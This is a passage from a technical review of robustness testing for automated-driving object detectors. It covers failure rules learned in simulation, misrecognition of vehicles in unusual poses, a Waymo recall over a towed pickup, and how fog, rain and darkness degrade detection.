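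The true shares must be much smaller. Unless a program specified otherwise, the software chose the car model uniformly from 14 and the weather from 14 types. Only about one scene in 14 at the traffic island therefore showed a PRANGER, and only some of those were within 8.84 metres. This gives upper limits for three of the rules:

| Situation | Conditions used for the limit | Scenes that match, at most | Failures that match, at most |
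|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traffic island | One model of 14 | 7.1% | 18% |
| 3. Merging cars | One weather type of 14, and 2 hours of 12 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 4. Four cars | One model of 14 for each of three cars | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The last column is the share of failures that match the rule, calculated as the share of matching scenes times the failure rate under the rule, divided by the original failure rate. At the traffic island, at least 82% of the failures fell outside the rule, and the detector failed on about 31% or more of the scenes that didn't match it, so the close PRANGER was only one of many cases it got wrong.

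Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rules had very low recall (the share of all failures that a rule matches) on the test scenes, in some cases zero. So few test scenes matched that they had to generate new ones to check the rules. The rule for four cars is an extreme case. A set of 950 scenes would contain on average 0.35 scenes with the three car models it requires, so the rule probably came from a single failed scene. It still raised the failure rate on new images from 10.4% to 57.3%, which is impressive, but it describes very few scenes.

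The rule for the T-junction is the exception. About 81% of the scenes meet its conditions on the hour and the weather, so it could cover a large part of the failures, depending on how often the first car stood within 11.3 metres. It also raised the failure rate the least. Rules for success can also be fairly broad. The best one for the traffic island had an F1 score of 0.52 and was right for 89.4% of the scenes it matched. Together, these figures imply that it matched about 37% of the successes.

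Kim and colleagues give no formula for coverage, so it is unclear what the reported values measure, and they aren't evidence that the rules cover most failures. Coverage cannot be the share of the feature space that meets all of a rule's conditions together, because the choice of models alone limits that share to the tiny values in the table. It also cannot be an average over features that counts every feature the rule leaves out as fully covered. The traffic island scenes had 16 features and the rule restricted three, so that average would be at least 13/16, or 0.81, but the reported value is 0.692.

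### Pedestrians that the table left out

Another problem at the T-junction was that Grand Theft Auto V put pedestrians near the camera, and SqueezeDet often labelled them as cars. Kim and colleagues could not remove or control the pedestrians, and the game supplied no data about them. The table therefore had no column for pedestrians, and no choice of rule could fix the problem.

If the detector found both cars in an image but also drew one box around a pedestrian, the image failed, because the F1 score was exactly 0.8, just short of a pass. Two scenes with identical rows in the table could therefore get different labels because a pedestrian happened to appear in only one.

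Kim and colleagues suspect that anchors did not beat decision trees at this junction because of the pedestrians, and they planned to move to simulators such as CARLA, where they could control pedestrians. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many failures involved a pedestrian. The rules may also have been weak because the listed features don't include how much of the second car is hidden, so the rule has no condition on occlusion. The hidden share depends on the positions and sizes of both cars, and a decision tree that splits on one feature at a time needs many splits to approximate it. A tester who repeated the experiment could add each car's visible share to the table.

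### Describing failures in photographs

Photographs don't come with a table of features, so researchers need other ways to describe groups of failures. One is to cluster images that a neural network represents similarly and then describe each cluster in words. *Domino*, a method from 2022, does this for networks that classify whole images. *VISLIX* (2025) points out that such methods are poorly suited to object detection, where both the object and its surroundings matter. It presents a tool that lets experts explore groups of detected objects and search them in ordinary language.

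Clusters can be hard to interpret or wrong. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) compares several methods on photographs of faces and finds Domino's descriptions less useful than groups based on features that people chose beforehand. On one of the five groups that Domino identified as weakest, the network did slightly better than on the data as a whole. The paper also applies its own method to pedestrians, using features drawn from a system's intended operating conditions and a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving images. This method is similar to Kim and colleagues' but uses real images instead of the game. Both can miss a cause that nobody listed.

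Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use a language model to suggest possible causes, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Some suggestions come from the model's general knowledge and others from descriptions of the images in the dataset. A second model, which takes both images and text, then judges how well each object fits a suggestion. It receives the object's box and a yes-or-no question, and its internal scores for the two answers give a number between 0 and 1:

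match = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

With a score of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88. Zhang and colleagues sort the objects by match and keep a suggestion if the detector's errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger. They measure the slope of errors against match within a sliding window and require the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. This guards against suggestions that merely sound plausible, but small windows can produce steep slopes by chance. For example, five objects with matches from 0.90 to 0.94 have a slope of 30 if the last three are errors. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more convincing check, a rank correlation test with a significance threshold.

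For their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues defined 21 kinds of detection failure from the mistakes of four detectors on more than 12,000 photographs, including 3,769 from KITTI. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these kinds. The new method reached a Precision@10 (the share of correct results among the ten ranked highest) of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had replaced all errors outside the 21 kinds with correct detections. A real test set contains many errors that belong to no group.

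This approach could have suggested "pedestrian near the camera" at the T-junction, although the game supplied no such feature. Its weakness is that a model's judgement replaces the exact values from the engine. Some suggestions are also hard for a program to measure. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), GPT-5.5 Thinking proposed risky groups of driving scenes and people reviewed the list. They dropped a group about interactions at pedestrian crossings because the available image statistics and detector outputs could not identify it reliably. The paper treats the groups that rely on detector outputs as rough stand-ins, not complete labels.

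Rules can also warn a car while it is driving. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learned readable rules from recorded drives and used them to predict when a detector would be unreliable. Each rule is built around a typical case, such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67. Conditions don't have to match this case exactly. Their degree of membership is

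membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is their distance from the typical case and σ is the spread of the group. Membership is 1 at the typical case and 0.5 at a distance of σ. For each group, Salvi and colleagues calculate how often the detector was wrong and add a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. On the recordings they tested, their monitor improved safety more than other monitors did while still letting the system operate.

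## Vehicles and other road objects in unusual poses

The cars in the Scenic experiments differed in position and heading, but they all stood on their wheels. A real road may also have a van on its side after a crash or a car hanging from a tow truck. Alcorn and colleagues tested such poses in 2018 by rotating 3D models freely in front of a virtual camera. Most of their results concern the classifier Inception-v3, which misclassified the objects in the great majority of poses. They also tested a detector, YOLOv3, on some of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, and it failed on about three quarters of them.

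These figures are less worrying for driving than they seem, because most of the poses rarely occur in traffic. Later studies with fairer sets of poses still found that rotation causes many errors, though nearly all of these studies tested classifiers rather than detectors.

### Millions of random poses

A pose consists of three position coordinates and three rotation angles. Yaw turns a car left or right, pitch raises or lowers its nose, and roll tips it onto its side. Alcorn and colleagues drew all six numbers at random and rendered a million poses of each object at each of three light levels. Only the object's centre had to lie within the picture, so the picture's edge could cut off part of a vehicle.

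The median of 3.09% correct labels conceals wide differences between the objects:

| Object | Poses with the right label |
|---|---|
| Umbrella | 49.88% |
| Street sign | 26.32% |
| Motor scooter | 20.49% |
| Fire engine | 4.31% |
| School bus | 3.48% |
| Pickup | 0.86% |
| Jeep | 0.29% |

Cars did so badly partly because of the list of labels. Inception-v3 assigns one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include jeep, pickup, minivan and beach wagon (an estate car) as separate classes. Calling the jeep a pickup therefore counted as an error, although the distinction doesn't matter for car detection. But this can't explain most of the errors. The typical object received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7, and ImageNet has far fewer than 240 kinds of car.

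The way of drawing the angles matters more. Suppose a classifier recognised a vehicle whenever its pitch and roll were both within 10 degrees of level, and never otherwise. It would be right in only

2 × (20 / 360)² ≈ 0.6%

of these poses. (The factor of 2 is there because half a turn in both pitch and roll puts the vehicle back on its wheels.) The jeep, moving van, beach wagon and minivan all scored between 0.29% and 0.66%. Scores this low are therefore compatible with a classifier that works quite well on upright vehicles, which make up nearly all traffic.

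### Errors after small rotations

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how little a pose has to change before the label does. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They then replaced one of the six numbers with 100 random new values, one at a time, and left the other five alone:

| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
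|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the box's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

These figures are all medians. The last column gives the smallest rotation that caused an error among 100 attempts. At a typical starting pose, at least one rotation of about 8 degrees caused an error, but many others of that size may not have.

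The starting poses also make the classifier look more fragile than it would be in traffic. They came from the random poses, of which only a few percent were correct, so many of them probably lay near the border between success and failure. Small rotations from an ordinary upright view do much less damage. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, turned 3D objects by 10 degrees either way from upright, and five newer classifiers were right on between 91.1% and 100% of the pictures. (They had picked objects that another network recognised when upright, which helps.)

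### Searching for a particular mistake

A tester can search for a pose that produces a particular wrong label, instead of counting errors. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with the 50 wrong labels that came up most often for each object. They compared three methods of searching from a starting pose. Each search started from the best of 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances, and ran for 100 iterations.

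Random search draws more poses, concentrating on the distances where the target label had scored best. The other two methods move the object in small steps that reduce a loss L, which is low when the network gives the target label a high probability. To choose a step, they need the slope of L with respect to each number in the pose.

An ordinary renderer doesn't supply that slope. Each pixel shows either the object or the background, so when an edge moves slightly, the pixel stays the same or jumps to another colour. The finite-difference method gets around this by rendering the object twice, once on each side of its current pose:

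slope ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h

Here w is one of the numbers in the pose and h is 0.001. If L is 2.3004 with the object slightly farther forward and 2.2996 with it slightly farther back, the slope is 0.0008 / 0.001 = 0.8. The method multiplies this by a step size of 0.001 and moves the object back by 0.0008 units. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are treated as close together. The pose therefore has nine numbers, and each step takes 18 renders, two per number.

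A differentiable renderer blends the colours near an edge, so that a pixel changes gradually as the edge passes over it. Software can then calculate all the slopes at once by working backwards from the label through the network and the renderer. In principle this is far more efficient, but here it did worst:

| Method | Searches that reached the target label | Highest probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
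| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Alcorn and colleagues found the gradients from the differentiable renderer surprisingly noisy. They also warn that the renderer's results aren't directly comparable with the others, because its lighting and surface detail differed slightly. The advantage of finite differences over random search may be smaller than it looks. If random search rendered one pose per iteration, as its description suggests, finite differences rendered about 18 times as many images. The hit rates are high partly because every target was a label that random poses had already produced.

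### What counted as an error for YOLOv3

YOLOv3 had learned from COCO, which has 80 classes of object. Alcorn and colleagues kept the 13 objects that have a class in both COCO and ImageNet and that YOLOv3 labelled well in ordinary views. For each of them, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. Here are YOLOv3's scores for eight of the objects:

| Object | Label required | Ordinary views | Poses Inception-v3 got right | Poses Inception-v3 got wrong |
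|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | Bus | 100% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Moving van | Truck | 100% | 80.0% | 1.1% |
| Trailer truck | Truck | 100% | 73.3% | 1.9% |
| Police van | Car | 100% | 83.3% | 4.1% |
| Beach wagon | Car | 94.4% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Street sign | Stop sign | 86.1% | 86.7% | 25.0% |
| Motor scooter | Motorcycle | 100% | 60.0% | 28.4% |
| Jeans | Person | 100% | 96.7% | 69.9% |
| Average of all 13 | | 93.8% | 81.0% | 24.5% |

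The published error rate of 75.5% is an average over vehicles and other objects, and YOLOv3 did much worse on the vehicles. It was right in only about 5% of the selected poses for the five vehicles with four or more wheels. Objects such as the umbrella and the empty jeans, which counted as correct if the detector returned "person", raised the average accuracy.

It is less clear what YOLOv3 did wrong in these pictures. The supplement defines accuracy as the number of correct labels divided by the number of boxes, and adds that nobody measured the IoU. By that definition, a picture without a box would not count. But the supplement's counts are out of 1,350 per object, the number of pictures, so a picture without a box seems to have counted as an error. The definition and the counts agree only if YOLOv3 drew exactly one box in every picture.

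The 75.5% therefore probably includes both missed objects and objects that got a box but the wrong label. A car approaching an overturned van may drive on if the detector draws no box, whereas a box labelled "boat" at least marks an obstacle. The test also counted a badly placed box as correct if its label was right. Sorting the detector's output for all 17,550 pictures into missing boxes, wrong labels and misplaced boxes would show how common each error is.

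Alcorn and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that errors transfer from one network to another. Judging this requires knowing how often the second network fails on random poses. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of the selected poses but also on 99.67% of random ones, so selection made almost no difference. Alcorn and colleagues don't report a failure rate on random poses for YOLOv3. Its much better score on poses that Inception-v3 got right (81.0%) shows that the two networks tend to succeed on the same poses, but that could simply be because both do well when an object is large and close to upright.

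### Rotation or distance?

Distance seriously complicates this experiment. In the table of single changes, moving an object to a random distance caused errors about as often as a random pitch or roll. The ordinary views, on which Inception-v3 was right 83.23% of the time, showed the objects at 4, 6 and 8 units from the camera. The random poses covered a range of 28 units in depth. If that range began 2 units from the camera, as it did with the differentiable renderer, 79% of the random poses put the object beyond 8 units. At the far end, the object would look about a quarter as wide as at 8 units. Size alone therefore probably caused some of the errors.

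A small extra test in the supplement helps to separate the effect of rotation from that of position and distance. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random poses with five balls, whose outline doesn't change when they turn. The error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for three footballs, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a table tennis ball. Random positions and distances therefore don't cause many errors in Inception-v3 by themselves, at least for an object as distinctive as a football. The volleyball and table tennis ball often received sensible wrong labels, such as "golf ball".

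In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) separated rotation from distance by keeping each object at a fixed distance in the centre of the picture. They rotated 17 objects, including a fire engine, a jeep and a garbage truck, about one axis at a time in steps of 2 degrees, on two natural backgrounds and a grey one. They left out yaw for the fire engine and similar objects, since a side view of a truck is not unusual. They tested 38 classifiers on the resulting 27,540 pictures.

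Every classifier did worse on the rotated objects than on nearly upright ones. The average loss was 29.5 percentage points, and accuracy was lowest around 90 degrees. The best network, a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, lost only 14.5 points. These results are much milder than the median accuracy of 3.09% for older networks, partly because the networks were newer, but also because the objects were centred, constant in size and rotated about only one axis.

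When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes at once, accuracy fell by another 6 to 16.5 points. They then made the objects smaller as well, and the total loss rose to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple formula predicted the combined accuracy well for most networks:

P(correct when rotated and small) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when small)

A network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 90% of small ones should therefore be right on 72% of objects that are both rotated and small. Abbas and Deny tested only rotation and size. If the formula also holds for other changes, a network that handles each one fairly well can still fail often when several occur together, as with a distant overturned car at night.

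Abbas and Deny also tested networks on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on a set of ordinary photographs, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. They point out that walking around an object doesn't necessarily reveal all its strange sides. The result is reassuring about cars seen from unusual directions but is little help in judging how networks handle cars on their roofs.

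### Would people recognise these objects?

Some views contain too little information for anyone to identify the object. Abbas and Deny give the example of a jeep seen from below, which could be almost any car. If most of the failures came from such views, they would reveal little about the networks.

Alcorn and colleagues had only indirect evidence, which doesn't establish that a person would have done better on the random poses. Inception-v3 scored well on ordinary renders. It also mislabelled real photographs of objects in strange poses, so its failures weren't limited to computer graphics.

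Ollikka and colleagues put this to the test. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and rotated, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. They gave the same choice to five classifiers and seven models that process both images and text:

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
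| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy in this test, so the classifiers' 67.1% overstates how well they did. If a classifier can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 67.1% then corresponds to working out about 34% of the answers.

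The choice of pictures somewhat biased the comparison against the networks. Ollikka and colleagues included 45 rotated pictures because EfficientNet got them wrong, and they used its wrong answer as the alternative name. But this doesn't fully explain the gap between people and networks, at least for the five classifiers tested. On the 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the classifiers still averaged only 80.0%, while people were almost perfect.

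This largely answers the objection for clearly visible objects in the middle of a picture, but not for the tiny or cut-off objects among Alcorn and colleagues' poses. People might also have found it harder to name the objects without two options to choose from. When they had unlimited time, they took 2 seconds on average. Drivers don't always have that long, though they rarely need to name an obstacle to brake for it.

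Gemini 1.5 Flash's good score shows that a trained network can handle these rotations. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model made better use of the two names or had been trained on different data. All the models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking can't be used to judge current ones.

### Looking for the worst viewpoints

Random poses give an average, whereas a safety engineer may care more about the worst view that could plausibly occur. A single bad pose is of limited use for this, since nobody can place a real camera at exactly that angle. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, therefore searched for whole regions of bad viewpoints. Their method adjusts a probability distribution over camera positions and angles to maximise

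average loss + λ × entropy

The loss is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, so the second term keeps it from shrinking to a single point. The constant λ balances the two terms.

Dong and colleagues generated the pictures with neural radiance fields, networks that learn from many views of an object how it looks from other directions. They tested 100 objects and limited the camera's tilt so that people could still recognise them. ResNet-50, a common classifier, was wrong on about 19% of natural views. When only the angle changed, it was wrong on 52% of random viewpoints and 84% of viewpoints drawn from the distribution that the search had found. When only the position changed, by much less than in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 38% and 55%. Dong and colleagues then collected bad viewpoints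 into a benchmark, ImageNet-V. The accuracy of 40 classifiers dropped significantly on it.

In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of search to models that combine images and text. Their software takes one photograph, cuts out the object, reconstructs it in 3D, turns or moves it, and blends it back into the scene. Random changes lowered the accuracy of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, from 98.0% to 62.6%, and the worst changes lowered it to 18.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about images fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random changes and to 50.3% with the worst ones.

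These drops probably overstate the effect of pose. The baseline is the untouched photograph rather than a reconstruction of the object in its original pose, so the drops also include errors caused by flaws in the reconstruction. When Ruan and colleagues arranged 12 real objects in the poses they had found, OpenCLIP was right in 51.3% of the video frames, compared with none of the generated pictures. Its accuracy was still far below the 100% it reached in normal poses.

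None of this later work measures whether a detector finds a vehicle and draws the correct box around it. Tests of current car detectors on tilted or overturned vehicles are hard to find, and YOLOv3 is too old to represent current detectors. Classifiers trained on larger datasets do better, which suggests that newer detectors might too, but this would need to be tested.

### Training on strange poses

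The obvious remedy is to add strange poses to the training images. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. They added 30 new classes to ImageNet's 1,000, one for each 3D model, and filled each with 1,300 pictures of poses that a classifier had confidently mislabelled. After training, either the ordinary label or the new one counted as correct. They then tested the network on a million new random poses of each object, and did the same with seven other 3D models from classes it had trained on, such as a different school bus:

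| Median error rate on random poses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 models used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven new models of the same kinds | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| The 30 models, confident errors only | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Seven new models, confident errors only | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network learned to recognise the particular bus in the training set from nearly any angle, but this helped very little with another bus. With only one 3D model per class, the network could tell the 30 objects apart by details such as a certain shade of paint, and the plain grey background showed that a picture belonged to one of the new classes. Alcorn and colleagues suspected this and thought that many more 3D models might help, but no suitable public collection existed at the time.

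Researchers have since tried training with more objects. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) uses 1,000 objects in 100 classes. The training alternates between searching for the viewpoints that currently cause the highest loss and adjusting the classifier to reduce that loss. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) extend this work in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, explaining that objects of the same category can share one distribution of bad viewpoints. This makes sense if the viewpoints that confuse the classifier for one bus also confuse it for other buses. Both papers report significant improvements for several kinds of classifier.

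*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and instead generates other views of the object, 60 in its tests with 3D models, so that the classifier can work from a more typical one. The input pictures in those tests show objects only from above or the side, so they don't include the underside of an overturned car.

### A pickup truck towed at an angle

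An unusual orientation can also cause a crash after the system has detected the vehicle. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing improperly. The pickup faced backwards and was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane, according to Highways News' *Waymo issues driverless recall after double collision with lorry*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

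*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is based on information that Waymo submitted. It describes a towed vehicle that stays at an angle to the one in front and doesn't follow in its track. The report says Waymo's software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" in that situation. Waymo (2024) gives the same cause and says it began updating the software on 20 December 2023. The recall covered up to 444 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2024).

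This fault was in motion prediction, not detection. Software has to detect a vehicle before it can predict its path. Most tests with rendered scenes score only the boxes in single images, so they would have missed the fault as long as the box around the pickup was correct. To catch it, a tester would need a moving scene in which a vehicle points one way and travels another, and would have to score the predicted path.

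## Light, weather and time of day

Inception-v3 misclassified most of the randomly rotated objects at all three light levels that Alcorn and colleagues tried, so lighting was not the main problem in their test. Lighting and weather can be the main problem on a road, because darkness, fog and rain change how even ordinary upright cars look.

Fremont and colleagues tested this in Grand Theft Auto V with the SqueezeDet that they had trained on 4,000 general scenes of one to four cars. They generated one test set at noon in sunshine and another at midnight in rain:

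| Test images | Precision | Recall | Missed, per 100 cars | Wrong boxes, per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1 | 92.6 | 7 | 19 |
| Sunny noon | 85.7 | 94.3 | 6 | 16 |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8 | 92.8 | 7 | 35 |

The last two columns follow roughly from the first two. At midnight, for example, about 93 correct boxes per 100 cars made up 72.8% of all boxes, so the number of wrong ones was

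92.8 / 0.728 − 92.8 ≈ 35

The detector found almost as many cars on rainy nights as at noon, but it drew more than twice as many wrong boxes. The general test set had 200 images with about 500 cars. If the noon and rainy-night sets were the same size, the 1.5-point drop in recall could easily be chance, but the 12.9-point drop in precision is far too large to be. Loose boxes can't explain most of the extra errors, because they would have lowered recall too. The detector may have boxed lights or their reflections on the wet road, but Fremont and colleagues don't report what the wrong boxes contained.

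Fremont and colleagues changed the hour and the weather together, so the drop in performance could come from the darkness, the rain or the combination. Two more test sets, one at noon in rain and one at midnight in dry weather, would have separated the effects. They suspected that the training set had too few rainy nights, since their program generated rain less often than sunshine. A detector trained on equal numbers of rainy and sunny scenes might have done about as well at midnight as at noon.

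### Changing one condition at a time

Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *SHIFT*, separated weather from time of day. They generated 2.5 million labelled images in CARLA, trained the detector Faster R-CNN on 50,000 images from clear days, and tested it on different weather by day and on different hours in clear weather:

| Condition | Main simulator settings | mAP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Little or no cloud, sun at least 5° above the horizon | 46.9 | |
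| Partly cloudy | Cloud 25–70% | 47.4 | +1% |
| Overcast | Cloud 100% | 41.1 | −12% |
| Rain | Rain 20–100%, cloud 70–100% | 41.3 | −12% |
| Fog | Fog 30% or 90%, cloud 60% or 80% | 21.0 | −55% |
| Dawn or dusk | Sun between −1° and 4° | 37.3 | −20% |
| Night | Sun between −2° and −5° | 15.4 | −67% |

Night and fog lowered the score by far the most. Rain lowered it no more than a fully overcast sky without rain, so the clouds may account for most of the loss on rainy days. But these scores are averages over six classes, including pedestrians and bicycles. In a separate error analysis, Sun and colleagues found that average precision for cars alone fell by 40% in rain and 74% in fog, though they don't name the detector.

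Most of the errors in that analysis were missed objects, because bad weather lowered the detector's confidence below the threshold. The opposite happened in Grand Theft Auto V, and the training images are a likely reason. Fremont and colleagues' detector was trained on images from varied weather and times of day, while the detectors in *SHIFT* were trained only on clear daytime images. *SHIFT* also has many more small objects. In 41% of its boxes, the square root of the area is below 15 pixels, and objects that small show little detail even in clear weather.

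Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, isolated fog completely. They recorded drives in CARLA and calculated fog onto the finished images, so each scene exists in clear air and in three densities of fog, with exactly the same vehicles. The colour I of each pixel is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−β × d)

J is the pixel's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. The difference in brightness between two points at the same distance, such as a car's dark window and its white door, shrinks by the factor t. Visibility is the distance at which only 5% of this contrast remains, which is about 3/β, or 50 metres when β is 0.06 per metre.

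The detector was YOLOv8-m. Panwar and colleagues started from weights trained on COCO, trained it further on clear CARLA images, and tested it on 7,188 images at each density:

| Visibility | Contrast left at 30 m | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 0.692 | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| 165 m | 58% | 0.561 | 0.818 | 0.558 |
| 100 m | 41% | 0.459 | 0.775 | 0.440 |
| 50 m | 17% | 0.272 | 0.689 | 0.253 |

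Missed vehicles per 100 rose from about 38 in clear air to 75 in the densest fog. Wrong boxes fell slightly, from about 15 to 11, so precision dropped only because correct boxes fell faster.

Some of these misses should not count as errors, because the ground truth includes vehicles up to 100 metres away at every fog density, even when visibility is 50 metres. This can explain only a small part of the drop in recall, since a second YOLOv8-m, trained on dense fog, reached a recall of 0.591 on the same images. Most of the vehicles that the first detector missed were therefore detectable, and it missed them because it had never learned to recognise vehicles in fog.

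Rain is harder to isolate, because it normally comes with clouds and puddles. For *Challenges of YOLO-Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain*, Kim, Jeon and Lim (2023) recorded one 20-second drive in CARLA and drew raindrops onto its 200 images afterwards. They increased the rainfall from 0 to 100 millimetres an hour in steps of 10 and ran three versions of YOLO with COCO weights. Average precision for cars declined gradually. For the best version, YOLOv7x, it fell from 0.669 to 0.46, a loss of 31%.

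The steps look more exact than they are. To convert rainfall into a number of drops, Kim, Jeon and Lim used the formula

rainfall = 0.03 × drops + 3.88

which puts about 3,200 drops in an image at 100 millimetres an hour. The formula comes from comparisons with real rain of 10 to 30 millimetres an hour, so the upper seven steps are extrapolations. The drive also contained only six different cars.

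*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) describes a similar test with physically modelled rain on KITTI photographs. At 200 millimetres an hour, all six detectors did at least 12% worse than in clear weather, and three did 25 to 30% worse. The nominal rainfall was twice that in the CARLA images but reduced performance no more. The two tests used different detectors and different methods of drawing rain, and a threshold in millimetres per hour probably wouldn't carry over from one method to the other.

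The effect of rain on a particular car is also hard to predict. In an earlier version of the KITTI study, *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), performance fell roughly in proportion to depth in fog but changed chaotically in rain, with drops and streaks covering some objects much more than others. Most of the detectors could still find large objects facing the camera.

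### Locating a threshold

A tester must choose the lowest acceptable score before working out how much fog is too much. Suppose YOLOv8-m must find at least half of the vehicles. In the *FogDrive* results, recall falls below 0.5 somewhere between visibilities of 165 and 100 metres. Linear interpolation between the two fog densities puts the crossing at a β of about 0.024 per metre, or a visibility of 125 metres. The tester can generate new images at that density, check whether recall is above or below 0.5, and repeat this on the interval that still contains the crossing.

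This works only if the score falls steadily, and the size of the test set limits its precision. With 1,000 vehicles, a recall near 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Given the slope between these two densities, that is an error of about 8 metres in visibility, so steps much finer than that would be pointless without more images.

A threshold may also be specific to the simulator. In *SHIFT*, the score falls from 37.3 at dawn and dusk to 15.4 at night, although the sun's height differs by only a few degrees between the two groups. On a real road, the sky is still fairly bright when the sun is 2 to 5 degrees below the horizon, since civil twilight lasts until 6 degrees. The result therefore measures how the detector performs in CARLA's darkness, but a car maker couldn't use "2 degrees below the horizon" as a limit for safe operation.

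For driving, the more useful threshold is the stopping distance, which the stop-sign tests in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* calculate as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 miles per hour (48.3 km/h) and with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt with a friction of 0.75, and 51 metres on wet asphalt with a friction of 0.25. Rain can therefore delay detection and also require it to happen sooner.

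The researchers judged every simulated drive by the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres, even in heavy rain. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in a downpour would therefore pass, although the car probably could not stop in time. This standard was useful for comparing detectors under different conditions, but it was too lenient for judging whether a wet drive was safe.

### Two conditions at once

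Sweeps of single conditions don't show what happens when several occur together. To find out, the tester needs all four combinations of, for example, fog and darkness:

interaction = (fog at night − clear at night) − (fog by day − clear by day)

Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.9 on a clear day, 0.7 in fog by day and 0.6 on a clear night. If the effects of fog and darkness add up, it should be 0.4 in fog at night. If the tester measures 0.1 instead, the interaction is −0.3, so the detector does much worse than expected from testing fog and darkness separately.

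The stop-sign study tested every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, which gives 243 weather and light conditions. It ran each condition at four levels of occlusion, for 972 drives in all. The study used five detectors with COCO weights: YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and three relatives of DETR. Fog and sun height had the greatest effect. For YOLOv8, confidence varied most when the thickest fog coincided with a sun below the horizon. But that combination would probably be the worst even if the effects of fog and darkness simply added up, so the result doesn't prove that they interact. The findings also may not carry over to cars, because a stop sign is flat, red and much smaller.

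The grid is too coarse for one well-known hazard, a low sun on a wet road. Its three sun heights were −10, 23 and 57 degrees. A smooth wet road acts like a mirror, and with the camera at height H it reflects the sun from a point at the distance

H / tan(sun height)

For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the sun's reflection on the road is 3.5 metres ahead when the sun is at 23 degrees, often below the edge of the picture. The reflection is 17 metres ahead with the sun at 5 degrees and 43 metres ahead at 2 degrees, where the glare can cover the wheels and lower edges of other cars. A second round of tests with finer steps included lower sun angles, such as 10 degrees in one drive, but that drive also had heavy rain, fog and a tree in front of the sign, so nobody could tell how much of the failure was due to glare.

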